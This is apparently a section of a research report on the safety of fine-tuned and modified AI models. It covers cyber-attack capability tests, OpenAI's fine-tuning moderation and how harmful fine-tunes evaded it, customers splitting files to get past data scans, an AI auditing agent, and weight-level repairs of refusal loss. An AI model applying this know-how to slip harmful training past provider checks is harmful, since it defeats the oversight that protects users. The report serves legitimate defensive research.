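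The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Experts built weaknesses into it that allow a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institutes gave Kimi K3 ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack once. GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, reached step 11, and the best US models reached step 28.5. According to TechInformed, the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the difference between 17 and 28.5 is greater than it looks.

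Even this test is limited, because nobody defends the simulated network and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate precisely how often a model succeeds, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

That uncertainty makes it expensive for a firm to compare two versions of a model. Suppose the original completes the attack in 10 per cent of attempts and the modified version in 30 per cent. The firm would need about 60 attempts with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by the formula for comparing compliance rates. If every attempt used the full 100 million tokens, the test would use 12 billion tokens and cost $12,000 at an assumed price of one dollar per million. The firm would need fewer attempts if it counted the steps reached, but then it would have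 to decide how much each step is worth. It would also need access to the simulated network, or people who could build one, and someone able to tell from the logs why an attempt had failed.

Safeguards also make it harder to measure a model's capabilities. The institutes tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a task might still be able to do it. A company that uses a hosted model would rarely get permission to do this, and its provider might flag the test as an attack. If the company fine-tunes the model and its score then rises, the model may have become more skilled, or it may only be refusing less often. To find out which, someone has to read the test records and separate refusals from failed attempts. This problem did not arise with Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

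### Elicitation failure

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model can give. Goemans and colleagues use "elicitation failure" to describe cases where upstream developers find it harder to discover what others will be able to do with their models. Downstream developers can have the same problem, because a low score on a dangerous-capability test may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the tester used a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts.

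Changes to a model's training can raise its test scores substantially. The Interconnects newsletter article *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* gives the example of OLMoE, a small open language model. Its developers raised its average score from 35 to 48 by improving the last stages of training, while leaving most of the original training unchanged. Anyone who tested only the first version would have underestimated what the original training made possible.

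More often, a firm will miss a dangerous gain because it never looks for one. The bug-finding company's benchmark measures whether the tool can locate a flaw, and perhaps whether it can produce an input that triggers it. On ExploitBench's scale, these are early stages of an attack. Finding a bug to fix it takes much of the same work as finding one to exploit it: reading unfamiliar code, guessing what could go wrong, running a test and learning from the result. As the tool improves at this work, it may or may not also get better at completing an attack. Kimi K3, for example, got through many of the early stages but never reached the last one. A company with only its own benchmark cannot tell whether its tool has become better at completing attacks. The same applies to any firm that trains a model to write better code, as Cursor did with Composer 2.

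A general test of ability would not settle whether a modification has made a model more capable, because a model can be more advanced in one skill than it is overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released two months later. That gap is modest, but fine-tuning for one skill could make it much wider.

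Without a government's resources, the company can still run the original and modified models on a public test such as ExploitBench, with the same tools and token limit, and record refusals separately. It should use its own scaffold for both, since that is probably the best one it has for this kind of work. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, scored 24 per cent. If the modified model scores 5 per cent, the company has probably added little to what an attacker could already do, but if the model scores 40 per cent, the company needs outside help.

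The company should also consider who can access the model. A customer who only receives a list of bugs can do little else with the tool, so testing the finished product may be enough. If the company publishes its modified weights, other people can add better scaffolds, so a test with the company's own scaffold gives only a lower bound on what they could achieve.

### Safety margins in upstream testing

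Upstream developers could do part of this work in advance. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models with the best enhancements available and treating the results as a lower bound. They also propose a "safety buffer", in which the developer adds protections, such as restricting access, before the model reaches the level it considers dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included such a margin. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and the threshold as met once the model passed half the tasks.

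The developer can use the compute-equivalent gain to choose the size of the margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50 on the earlier test, where tenfold compute adds 5 points. To allow for enhancements worth a fivefold increase in compute, the developer should act at 46.5. To allow for a twentyfold gain, it should act at 43.5. If downstream developers combine two fivefold enhancements and the gains multiply, it should act at 43. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains are usually smaller than the product, but they had too little data to check.

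The argument for a margin is mostly practical. The upstream developer has the staff, the equipment and permission to switch off its own safeguards, and one thorough evaluation can serve thousands of customers. Williams and colleagues suggest that the upstream developer could also tell those customers when a modification is likely to exceed the margin. A downstream developer might then meet its obligations by staying within the limits of the upstream developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The clinic firm cannot measure whether its model has become better at designing a virus, but it can check whether it has used more training data, more attempts per answer or a different kind of tool than the upstream developer allowed for.

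Few firms could currently rely on such limits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, say that danger thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. They scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 17 per cent on risk analysis, which covers thresholds. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and a customer who doesn't know that level of risk cannot tell how much margin is left.

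The main objection is that upstream developers cannot anticipate every scaffold. Goemans and colleagues point out that a model's performance depends heavily on finding the best scaffold, which developers may not do before release. They add that a successful design spreads freely once someone publishes it. If builders like those in the experiment by Qian's group can write scaffolds cheaply, upstream developers will have many more designs to anticipate. They could respond with a very large margin, but Williams and colleagues warn that excessive restrictions would also block useful modifications.

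Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers instead ask what someone with given resources could achieve in a given time. They also suggest that developers keep testing after release, watching public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques. Testing after release would work fairly well for a hosted model, which the provider can still restrict, but much less well for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

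A margin therefore suits the ordinary tools and prompts that most firms use, since their effects are well known and usually small. When a product goes well beyond its base model, Goemans and colleagues think its builder is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility for the risk. That is reasonable for a team like Big Sleep's, which set out to find security flaws and had the expertise to judge the results. It is harder for the vaccine company, because the upstream developer cannot set a margin for data it has never seen. The company would have to arrange the test itself, and it may not know how to test a language model even though it knows a great deal about viruses.

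## OpenAI's fine-tuning service: customising a model without its weights

An upstream developer can test a modified model directly if it carries out the modification itself. In hosted fine-tuning, the provider receives the training data before training and holds the finished model, so it doesn't have to predict what the customer will do. OpenAI has run such a service for years but is now closing it.

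### From upload to deployment

Suppose the clinic firm became a customer while OpenAI was still accepting new ones. Under OpenAI's guide to the service, *Supervised fine-tuning*, the firm would upload a text file with one example on each line. Each example is a short conversation ending with the answer the model should learn to give, so each line would hold a transcript and the doctor's note. The minimum is ten examples, but OpenAI recommends starting with 50 good ones and adding more only if those help, so the firm might not need to upload most of its forty thousand notes.

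The firm chooses a base model, the number of passes through the data, the batch size and a multiplier for the learning rate. It can also upload a second file of examples, which OpenAI leaves out of training and uses to measure progress.

OpenAI scans the training file with a moderation system and blocks it if too many examples violate its usage policies. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm, illicit acts, and advice that violates OpenAI's policies. If the model fails too many tests in any category, OpenAI blocks it from deployment and tells the customer which category it failed.

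In February 2026, a customer posted the log of a fine-tuning job on OpenAI's developer forum, under the title *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. The customer submitted the job, for GPT-4.1 mini, at 15:31. OpenAI validated the files in seven seconds and trained the model for 47 minutes. The finished model was created at 16:18, and OpenAI began to evaluate it against the company's usage policies. An automated refusal test called refusals_v3 then hit an internal error on all three attempts, the last starting at 16:59, and the job failed. Other customers replied that they had the same problem with harmless data.

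If the model passes, the firm receives a name for it and sends requests to that name, as with any other OpenAI model. The firm also sees the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the words of the example answers, and the share of words or word fragments it predicts correctly. These figures can show whether the model is learning to write like the firm's doctors, but they don't measure refusals. OpenAI also saves a copy of the model after each of the last three passes through the training data, and the firm can send prompts to those copies too.

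The firm never receives the weights, so it can't record activations or measure how much training changed the weights. It also doesn't choose the requests OpenAI uses to test the model, and the guide doesn't describe a way for customers to see those requests or the replies that failed.

### What a pass or a failure reveals

OpenAI's tests compare the finished model with a threshold, not with the original model. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, but suppose it allowed 10 per cent of answers in a category to fail. A model whose failure rate had risen from 1 to 8 per cent would pass, and the clinic firm would not hear about the rise. The guide advises customers to run their own evaluations to check that the model suits their use.

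The tests can also miss much larger changes. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) trained eight harmful models through OpenAI's service, and all eight got past its checks. One was trained on the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. Someone would have to intend harm to make most of the eight, but a careless company could produce that one by accident.

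Customers get little information to help them fix a model that fails a safety check. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that GPT-4.1 mini failed when retrained on data that had passed earlier, with the same seed and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem and suggested waiting a day or two before trying again. In *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, a customer asked for a release note about a fix for errors in the refusal test and was told there was no further information to share.

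A model close to a threshold could also pass one test and fail the next by chance, since Fraser and colleagues found that repeated tests of a single saved model can give different totals. The clinic firm might be unable to tell from the message alone whether its notes had damaged the model, the model had failed by chance, or the test was broken. The internal errors came back in May 2026, according to *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*. The customer who reported them didn't know whether the finished model was usable, because OpenAI had created it before the test crashed.

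Customers complain even more about the scan of the training data. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a researcher who wanted to classify political speech had a file blocked and didn't learn which lines were at fault. OpenAI's support team suggested checking the data with the Moderation API, a tool anyone can use to screen text. Another customer did so and removed the 17 examples out of 900 that it flagged, but OpenAI still blocked the rest. Some customers resorted to splitting their files and submitting each piece separately to see which would get through.

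The scan therefore seems to apply a different standard from the public tool, perhaps one that also depends on the model. *Fine-tuning blocked* reports that the same dataset trained GPT-3.5 without trouble but was judged too unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini. In an older thread, *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, someone who appears to work for OpenAI wished for "better precision around which datasets were harmful vs not". The clinic firm's replies to patients would mention overdoses, self-harm and sexual health, so its dataset could plausibly be blocked too.

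These threads show that a customer with harmless data can lose days to a check they cannot examine. The threads can't be used to estimate how often jobs fail, because people go to them when something has gone wrong. A stricter scan would not guarantee a safe model either. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found that screening fine-tuning data has basic limits, because data that looks harmless can still produce harmful behaviour.

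If the clinic firm's model failed in one category, OpenAI would advise adding training examples that address it. The obvious examples are harmful requests followed by refusals, but a customer on the forum warns that the scan may block a file containing them because the requests themselves look harmful. The same customer suggests a lower learning rate or fewer passes, which the firm could try without changing its data. The firm could also test the saved copies from earlier passes, but an earlier copy may not be safer, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety often dipped in the first two passes and then recovered.

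### An AI auditor for fine-tuning jobs

Egler and colleagues built their eight harmful models to test a different kind of check. They gave an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it how dangerous the fine-tuning had made the model. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with no special training for the job.

A typical audit takes about 20 steps. The agent reads some training examples and guesses what they might have taught the model. It then sends the same prompts to both models and compares the replies. It can also run the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, either unchanged or rewritten to resemble the training data. Finally, it gives a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains it.

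The researchers ran 20 audits on each of the eight harmful models and on each of five models they had trained on ordinary data. They counted a score above a cut-off as a detection, and set the cut-off so that only 1 per cent of audits of harmless models exceeded it. With all its tools, the agent then scored above the cut-off in 56.2 per cent of audits of harmful models. The table shows how much the detection rate depends on which tools the agent can use.

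| What the auditor could use | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| Replies from both models | 1.4% |
| The standard harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and replies | 20.3% |
| Training data, replies and the standard requests | 35.6% |
| Training data, replies and requests adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| All tools, including data summaries and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

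The training data was the single most useful input, because the agent could learn from it what to try, including any cue that might trigger the misbehaviour.

The headline detection rate of 56.2 per cent depends on allowing one false alarm, which is a rate of 1 per cent because only 100 audits were of harmless models. With a cut-off strict enough to avoid that false alarm, the detection rate fell to 6.2 per cent. Combining audits looks more reliable. When another agent read the reports of ten audits that had used only the data and the replies, it detected 49.4 per cent of the harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single audit.

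A provider would also wrongly flag many customers. If it audited 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were attacks, with a 56.2 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false alarm rate, it would catch about 56 attacks and flag about 99 harmless jobs. Nearly two thirds of the flagged jobs would therefore be harmless.

Some of those false alarms would be useful warnings for the clinic firm. One of the five harmless models was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions that weakened refusals in many other experiments, and Egler and colleagues say that the agent sometimes noticed such weakening. They had to count this as an error because they were looking for attackers, but a well-meaning firm would want to know about it. The researchers also report that subtle, unintended damage remains hard to detect, and that a good enough auditor can get a harmful answer out of a harmless model. The firm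 should therefore worry about a harmful answer only if the original model doesn't give one to the same prompt.

The firm would have the auditing agent's three main inputs: the training data, which it supplied; access to the original model, for as long as OpenAI offers that model; and access to the fine-tuned model, once OpenAI releases it. Egler and colleagues have published the agent's code, so a software company without AI specialists could probably run it. The firm also knows where its notes came from and what the product is for, which OpenAI doesn't.

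OpenAI would still be the better auditor in some ways. It could examine a model that it had blocked, and it could give the agent access to activations, which Egler and colleagues expect would raise the detection rate. It could also send the model 330 harmful requests without risking suspension, whereas OpenAI flagged the account that Fraser and colleagues used for their safety tests. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention using an agent of this kind.

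### Help from the host, and its limits

A provider can keep monitoring a model after release. OpenAI says in *Safety checks* that it runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. According to privacy terms that a customer copied into *Is the data I upload for fine-tuning used by OpenAI?*, the company may also keep customers' requests and replies for up to 30 days, partly to identify abuse.

For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI also rates requests by risk. It warns organisations that repeatedly send high-risk requests and, if the requests continue, cuts off their access, usually after seven days. If an organisation labels each request with an anonymous code for the person who sent it, OpenAI can block only that person. The fine-tuning guide lists only models from the GPT-4.1 family, so these checks may not apply to fine-tuned models.

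OpenAI can also withdraw a model completely. A firm that runs downloaded weights has to arrange all of this itself, and if it has published its modified weights, it can't recall the copies.

The provider's tests are useful to a small firm despite their faults. The clinic firm might never think to test its note-writing tool for refusals, but OpenAI does so on every fine-tuning job. This may partly explain why GPT-4o-mini came out slightly safer in the experiments by Fraser and colleagues.

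Problems are much harder to diagnose and repair without the weights. Customers can't check the activations for warning signs, such as the toxic-persona feature that OpenAI's researchers found. They can make training gentler, but they can't add a rule that keeps the model close to its original behaviour or use repair methods that work directly on the weights. If OpenAI's checks miss a problem, customers can find it only by sending prompts that trigger it.

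### The end of the service

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would wind down the service. It has since set dates for retiring the base models, and when it retires one, it also switches off the models fine-tuned from it.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
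| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| 30 November 2026 | Evals, OpenAI's tool for testing models, is due to close |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions shut down, along with all models fine-tuned from them |

A model that the clinic firm trained in the first days of January would therefore work for less than two weeks. OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. Its normal minimum notice for generally available models is six months, and it gives no reason for the shorter period. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer had predicted six months' notice for GPT-4.1, and another worried about having wasted money on a model that would soon disappear. OpenAI says some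 customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

OpenAI says it is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because customers no longer need it as much. It told developers by email that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). Latent Space's *The End of Finetuning* (2026) speculates that a shortage of computing chips could also explain the decision.

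Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning still helps. Bolli (2026), on Microsoft's developer blog, reports that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to summarise medical articles raised its accuracy from 70–80 per cent to 88–95 per cent, with prompts less than half as long. This task is similar to the clinic firm's. But Bolli compares the fine-tuned model with the original GPT-4.1, so the result doesn't conflict with OpenAI's claim about newer models.

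### Testing again after a forced move

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models it will retire on 14 January. It advises customers to send representative requests to both the old model and the new one and compare their outputs, speed and cost. For the clinic firm, representative requests are consultations and patients' messages, which would not test refusals.

The firm would also have to repeat its tests with the few hundred harmful requests and the open-ended questions unrelated to its product, and its comparison of the model with and without the scaffold. None of the earlier results carry over, because both the model and the firm's changes to it will be different.

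The firm should also run the whole test set on the original and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 before the shutdown and keep every reply. It won't be able to prompt GPT-4.1 afterwards, but it could still use the saved replies to compare the new model with the old one prompt by prompt.

The closure of Evals, OpenAI's own tool for evaluating models, makes this harder. OpenAI tells customers in its fine-tuning guide to set up evaluations before they do anything else. It planned to make existing tests in Evals read-only on 31 October and recommended moving them to Promptfoo, another testing tool. A customer that hadn't moved its tests would have to rebuild them in the same few weeks that it was choosing a new model.

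A forced move does have one safety advantage. If fine-tuning had weakened the clinic model's refusals and nobody had noticed, the damage would disappear with the model. A firm with its own copy of the weights could keep running a damaged model for years.

### Where customers can go

Other large providers still offer hosted fine-tuning. Microsoft was promoting it for GPT-4.1 in February 2026, and its service also covers some open-weight models. Microsoft cites CoStar, which fine-tuned a small Mistral model for search on its property site, Homes.com. Microsoft's checks resemble OpenAI's. It screens the training data, names the types of harm it finds and doesn't charge for a job that fails this screening. It then tests the finished model before the customer can deploy it. Customers can't download the models they fine-tune through Microsoft's serverless service, so moving there would not solve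 the clinic firm's access problem.

Amazon offers fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock service, according to Sawers. Google offers fine-tuning for Gemini. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an evaluation that can run automatically after each job, but only if the customer asks for it. Google also hosts fine-tuning for open-weight models, including several versions of its Gemma 4, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*.

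A customer who moves to Google may face the same problem. In a thread that began with Ollar's *Request*, a developer who runs a Korean document-editing service on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro says that Google is discontinuing that model, and asks when they will be able to fine-tune a successor. StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026) reported in June that Google's list of supported models included Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. But in *Allowlist request*, from the same month, a customer wanted to fine-tune 3.1 Flash-Lite and could see only the 2.5 models.

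A firm can avoid these deadlines by running an open-weight model itself. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI products. Voss thinks developers have split into two groups. A few companies with their own machine-learning teams, such as Cursor, train models more than ever. Most others have stopped changing the model and work instead on the prompts, tools and tests around it. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which also sells such tools, so both companies have a commercial interest in this account. Neither Voss nor Sawers gives figures for how many customers are in each group.

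The clinic firm has no machine-learning team, so it would probably join the larger group. It could put a few example notes in a newer model's prompt and keep its scaffold. The firm would then have no fine-tuning damage to look for, but its prompts and tools could still change how the model behaves.

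## Repairing fine-tuned models when the weights are available

If the clinic firm downloads and fine-tunes an open-weight model instead of using a hosted one, it can make repairs that no customer of a hosted service can. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, tried several of these repairs on a model much like the one the firm wants. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model's score on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5 to 50.6 per cent. But its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent, and it began to answer questions about how to make illegal substances.

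The best repair took 4.3 seconds. It raised the refusal rate to 72.0 per cent, recovering about half of the lost refusals, and raised the medical score to 53.1 per cent. The repaired model still failed to refuse 28 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 13 per cent for the original model.

Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs built SafeTune, a software library that collects dozens of published repair methods. A developer can use it to run several methods on one model and score them with the same tests. Some methods change how the model trains, some edit the finished weights, and some alter the activations while the model runs.

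### Repairs during training

The simplest method is to mix safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals, into the training data. If they make up a share p of the examples, training minimises

L = (1 − p) L_task + p L_safety

where each L is the training loss on that kind of example. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, cite earlier work in which a share of 3 per cent was enough to improve safety. For forty thousand notes, that is about 1,200 extra examples. The firm needs control of the training data but not of the weights.

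Other methods constrain the update itself. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) treats this as a constrained optimisation problem. The aim is to find the weight change ΔW that makes the model best at its task while leaving its replies to harmful prompts as they were:

minimise L_task(W + ΔW), subject to f(x; W + ΔW) ≈ f(x; W) for every harmful prompt x

Here f(x; W) is the reply to x from a model with weights W. Nobody can check every harmful prompt, so practical methods use a sample. SafeGrad, one of the methods in SafeTune, compares two directions at each training step: g, which would improve the notes, and s, which would improve refusals on the sample. If they conflict (g · s is negative), it removes the conflicting part of g:

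g′ = g − (g · s / ‖s‖²) s

The new step is at right angles to s, so a small enough step improves the notes without weakening refusals on the sampled prompts. The firm has to replace its ordinary training program to do this, and the training takes hours.

### Repairs to the finished weights

A firm that has already trained its model can patch it. Task arithmetic adds a "safety vector" to the weights:

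θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + α (θ_safe − θ_original)

Here θ_safe is a copy of the original model that has had extra safety training, and α sets the strength of the patch. Setting α to 0.2 raised the medical model's HarmBench refusals to 72.0 per cent. At full strength, the same patch cut refusals to 13.5 per cent and the medical score to 20.7 per cent, so a firm that applied it without testing would have made its model far more dangerous.

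Projection needs no extra safety training. It assumes that the difference between a developer's chat model and the base model beneath it shows which directions in the weights matter for safety. The Safe LoRA method works on a low-rank adapter, one layer at a time:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's to get V.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖, a fast approximation to a projection onto the directions in V.
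3. Measure the cosine similarity between the adapter's change ΔW and its projected version CΔW.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

This method pulls the layers that deviate most from the presumed safety subspace back towards it. Hsu and colleagues found that about 11 per cent of layers needed this correction in Llama-2-7B, and up to 35 per cent in Llama-3-8B. *CSULoRA* (2026) describes a gentler version that shrinks the parts of the update outside the subspace instead of discarding them.

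Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same test to find suspect layers but repair them differently. They train a second adapter only on safety examples, at most 2,500 of them, and average the two adapters in the suspect layers:

ΔW_merged = α ΔW_task + (1 − α) ΔW_safety

They compared this with other repairs on models fine-tuned to answer biomedical research questions. The table shows the share of replies to harmful requests that an automatic judge marked as unsafe, and accuracy on the biomedical questions. RESTA, a form of task arithmetic, subtracts the weight changes of a deliberately unsafe model.

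| Repair | Llama-3.1-8B, unsafe replies | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Llama-2-7B, unsafe replies | Llama-2-7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.3% | 74.4% | 5.0% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 23.5% | 78.8% | 12.5% | 72.6% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 11.8% | 78.5% | 12.2% | 71.2% |
| RESTA | 10.3% | 75.7% | 5.8% | 57.1% |
| Safe LoRA | 16.7% | 78.3% | 10.7% | 71.4% |
| SafeMERGE | 9.1% | 79.0% | 8.1% | 72.2% |

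Mixing in safety examples almost completely repaired Llama-3.1 but barely helped Llama-2. RESTA made Llama-2 much safer by undoing nearly all of the fine-tuning, since accuracy fell back to within two points of the original model's. SafeMERGE did well on both models, although its inventors ran the comparison and chose the safety adapter that gave the fewest harmful replies. It was also the best repair for the medical model in tests by Seth and colleagues, who had not invented it. RESTA did poorly on the medical model, lowering the refusal rate on a second test set, AdvBench, from 81.5 to 76.5 per cent.

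Unlearning is slower because it trains the finished model again. The firm supplies harmful answers that the model should become less likely to give, and good answers that it should keep giving. This works only for harms that someone can write down in advance.

### How much the repairs restored

The best repair method seems to depend on the extent of the damage. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, and refusals fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data. The table shows the share of harmful requests refused in four of those combinations, averaged over seven test sets.

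| Model and training data | Original | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic was enough where fine-tuning had done little harm. Where the damage was worse, the methods that involve training repaired more of it. Guo and colleagues found that training examples with little gradient conflict can still cause most of the damage, so one might have expected SafeGrad to do worse than it did.

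Many of the repaired models refused more often than the original did, which isn't necessarily good. A model that refused everything would score 100 per cent on this measure, and these figures don't show how often the repaired models refused harmless requests. The clinic firm wanted fewer refusals of routine questions about doses, and a strong repair could easily bring those refusals back.

The methods' effects on usefulness varied widely. After the SafeGrad run, Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.9 points higher on maths and 10.1 points higher on law than after ordinary fine-tuning. A method called SCRUB reduced the maths score to zero. Seven other training methods barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not carry over to other model families. Seth and colleagues ran each combination only once, with a single training recipe, so small differences between the better methods mean little.

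### Steering and the Safety Direction Adapter

Activation steering leaves the weights alone. The developer runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts, takes the average difference between the activations as a direction v, and adds some of it to the activations h at chosen layers whenever the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The repair works only while the program running the model keeps making this addition, so the firm must build that step into its serving software.

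Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, turn the same idea into a permanent but removable change to the weights. They calculate it once from the original chat model and then apply it to any fine-tuned version of that model:

1. Run the original model on harmful and harmless prompts and record each layer's activations at the end of the prompt.
2. In each layer, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to length 1. This gives v.
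3. To each weight matrix W that writes to that layer's output, add ΔW = λv(vᵀW).

If W produced the output y before, it now produces y + λ(v · y)v. With λ = 0.2, the setting for the smaller models, the part of the output along v becomes 20 per cent larger and the rest stays the same. The change has the form of a very small low-rank adapter, so a firm can attach or detach it with standard tools. For a model with 1 or 2 billion parameters, finding the directions takes a minute or two on one older graphics processor.

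The test of the adapter covered eight public modifications of Llama-3.2-1B. Some had been deliberately made to stop refusing requests, so the averages reflect both deliberate and accidental damage. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. SafetyLock is a steering method.

| Version | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing cyber misuse | Answering harmless requests | General ability | Average |
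|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Modified, no repair | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| With the adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

The adapter improved refusals most, with little loss on other measures. Steering with SafetyLock nearly halved the share of harmless requests that the models answered. Still, the adapter lowered the average score of three of the eight modified models. The general ability test is a weak check here because the original model scored only 16.9. On four modifications of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the adapter raised the score for refusing harmful requests by 5.6 points but lowered the score for answering harmless ones by 7.6.

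The choice of harmless prompts also matters. Han and Takahashi first used prompts that test for excessive refusal and general knowledge. When they replaced these with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, the adapter produced a slight overall improvement in one of the models it had previously made worse.

These gains of a few points are uncertain because the judges often disagreed. Three language models judged each reply, usually by deciding whether it was a refusal. All three agreed on only 22.4 per cent of replies, less than the 25 per cent expected if each had tossed a coin. Some of the judges, if used alone, would have rated the small models as less safe with the adapter. Han and Takahashi use the majority verdict and treat the size of the gains as only a rough estimate.

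### What limited access rules out

The table sorts the main safeguards by the access they require.

| Safeguard | Prompts only | Hosted fine-tuning | Weights in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and replies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logging, and human approval of risky actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety examples in the training data | No | Yes, if the provider's data scan lets them through | Yes |
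| Gentler training (lower learning rate, fewer passes) | No | Usually | Yes |
| Constrained updates, such as SafeGrad | No | Only if the provider builds them in | Yes |
| Unlearning | No | No | Yes |
| Task arithmetic, projection and merging | No | No | Yes, with the right reference models |
| Activation steering | No | No | Yes |
| Probes and other checks on activations | No | No | Yes |

A firm with only prompt access can therefore contain a problem but cannot repair the model. Containment may be enough for the clinic firm, since adding a filter or requiring a doctor's approval can stop a dangerous output whatever caused it.

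Even full access to the weights may not provide everything needed for a repair. Safe LoRA requires both the base model and the chat model, and some developers release only one of them. A firm that modifies someone else's modified model may not know how that person trained it. The firm then cannot use SafeTune's constrained methods unless it starts again from the original model. If an outside company hosts the firm's open-weight model, the firm can usually patch the weights before uploading them, but it can steer activations only if the host's software allows it.

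### Whether having the weights is enough

Williams and colleagues suggested that a firm with the weights may be better equipped to find and reduce the risks it creates. The table supports them on the choice of tools, but it is less clear whether the firm would know that its model needed a repair or that a repair had worked.

Different safety tests can give conflicting results for the same model. After Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical data, it refused 79.5 per cent of HarmBench requests but only 22.1 per cent of AdvBench requests. A firm that ran only HarmBench would think the model nearly intact. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since HarmBench uses a trained judge, while the AdvBench score depends on whether the reply opens with a standard refusal phrase. Under AdvBench, a model that declines in its own words therefore counts as complying. The firm can settle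 this by reading some of the replies, but only if it has run both tests.

General tests can also miss the harm that matters most for a particular product. In a second case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Refusals on a general test fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. On prompts that tried to draw the model into unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3 per cent to zero, and the share of replies that gave reasons based on protected characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 67 to 96 per cent. Patching and steering together brought refusals back to 8.3 per cent, but 83 per cent of replies still gave such reasons. The percentages for the lending prompts are consistent with a test of just 24 prompts, in which case the repair gained two refusals. Someone who knew lending law had to think of this test, and access to the weights doesn't help with that.

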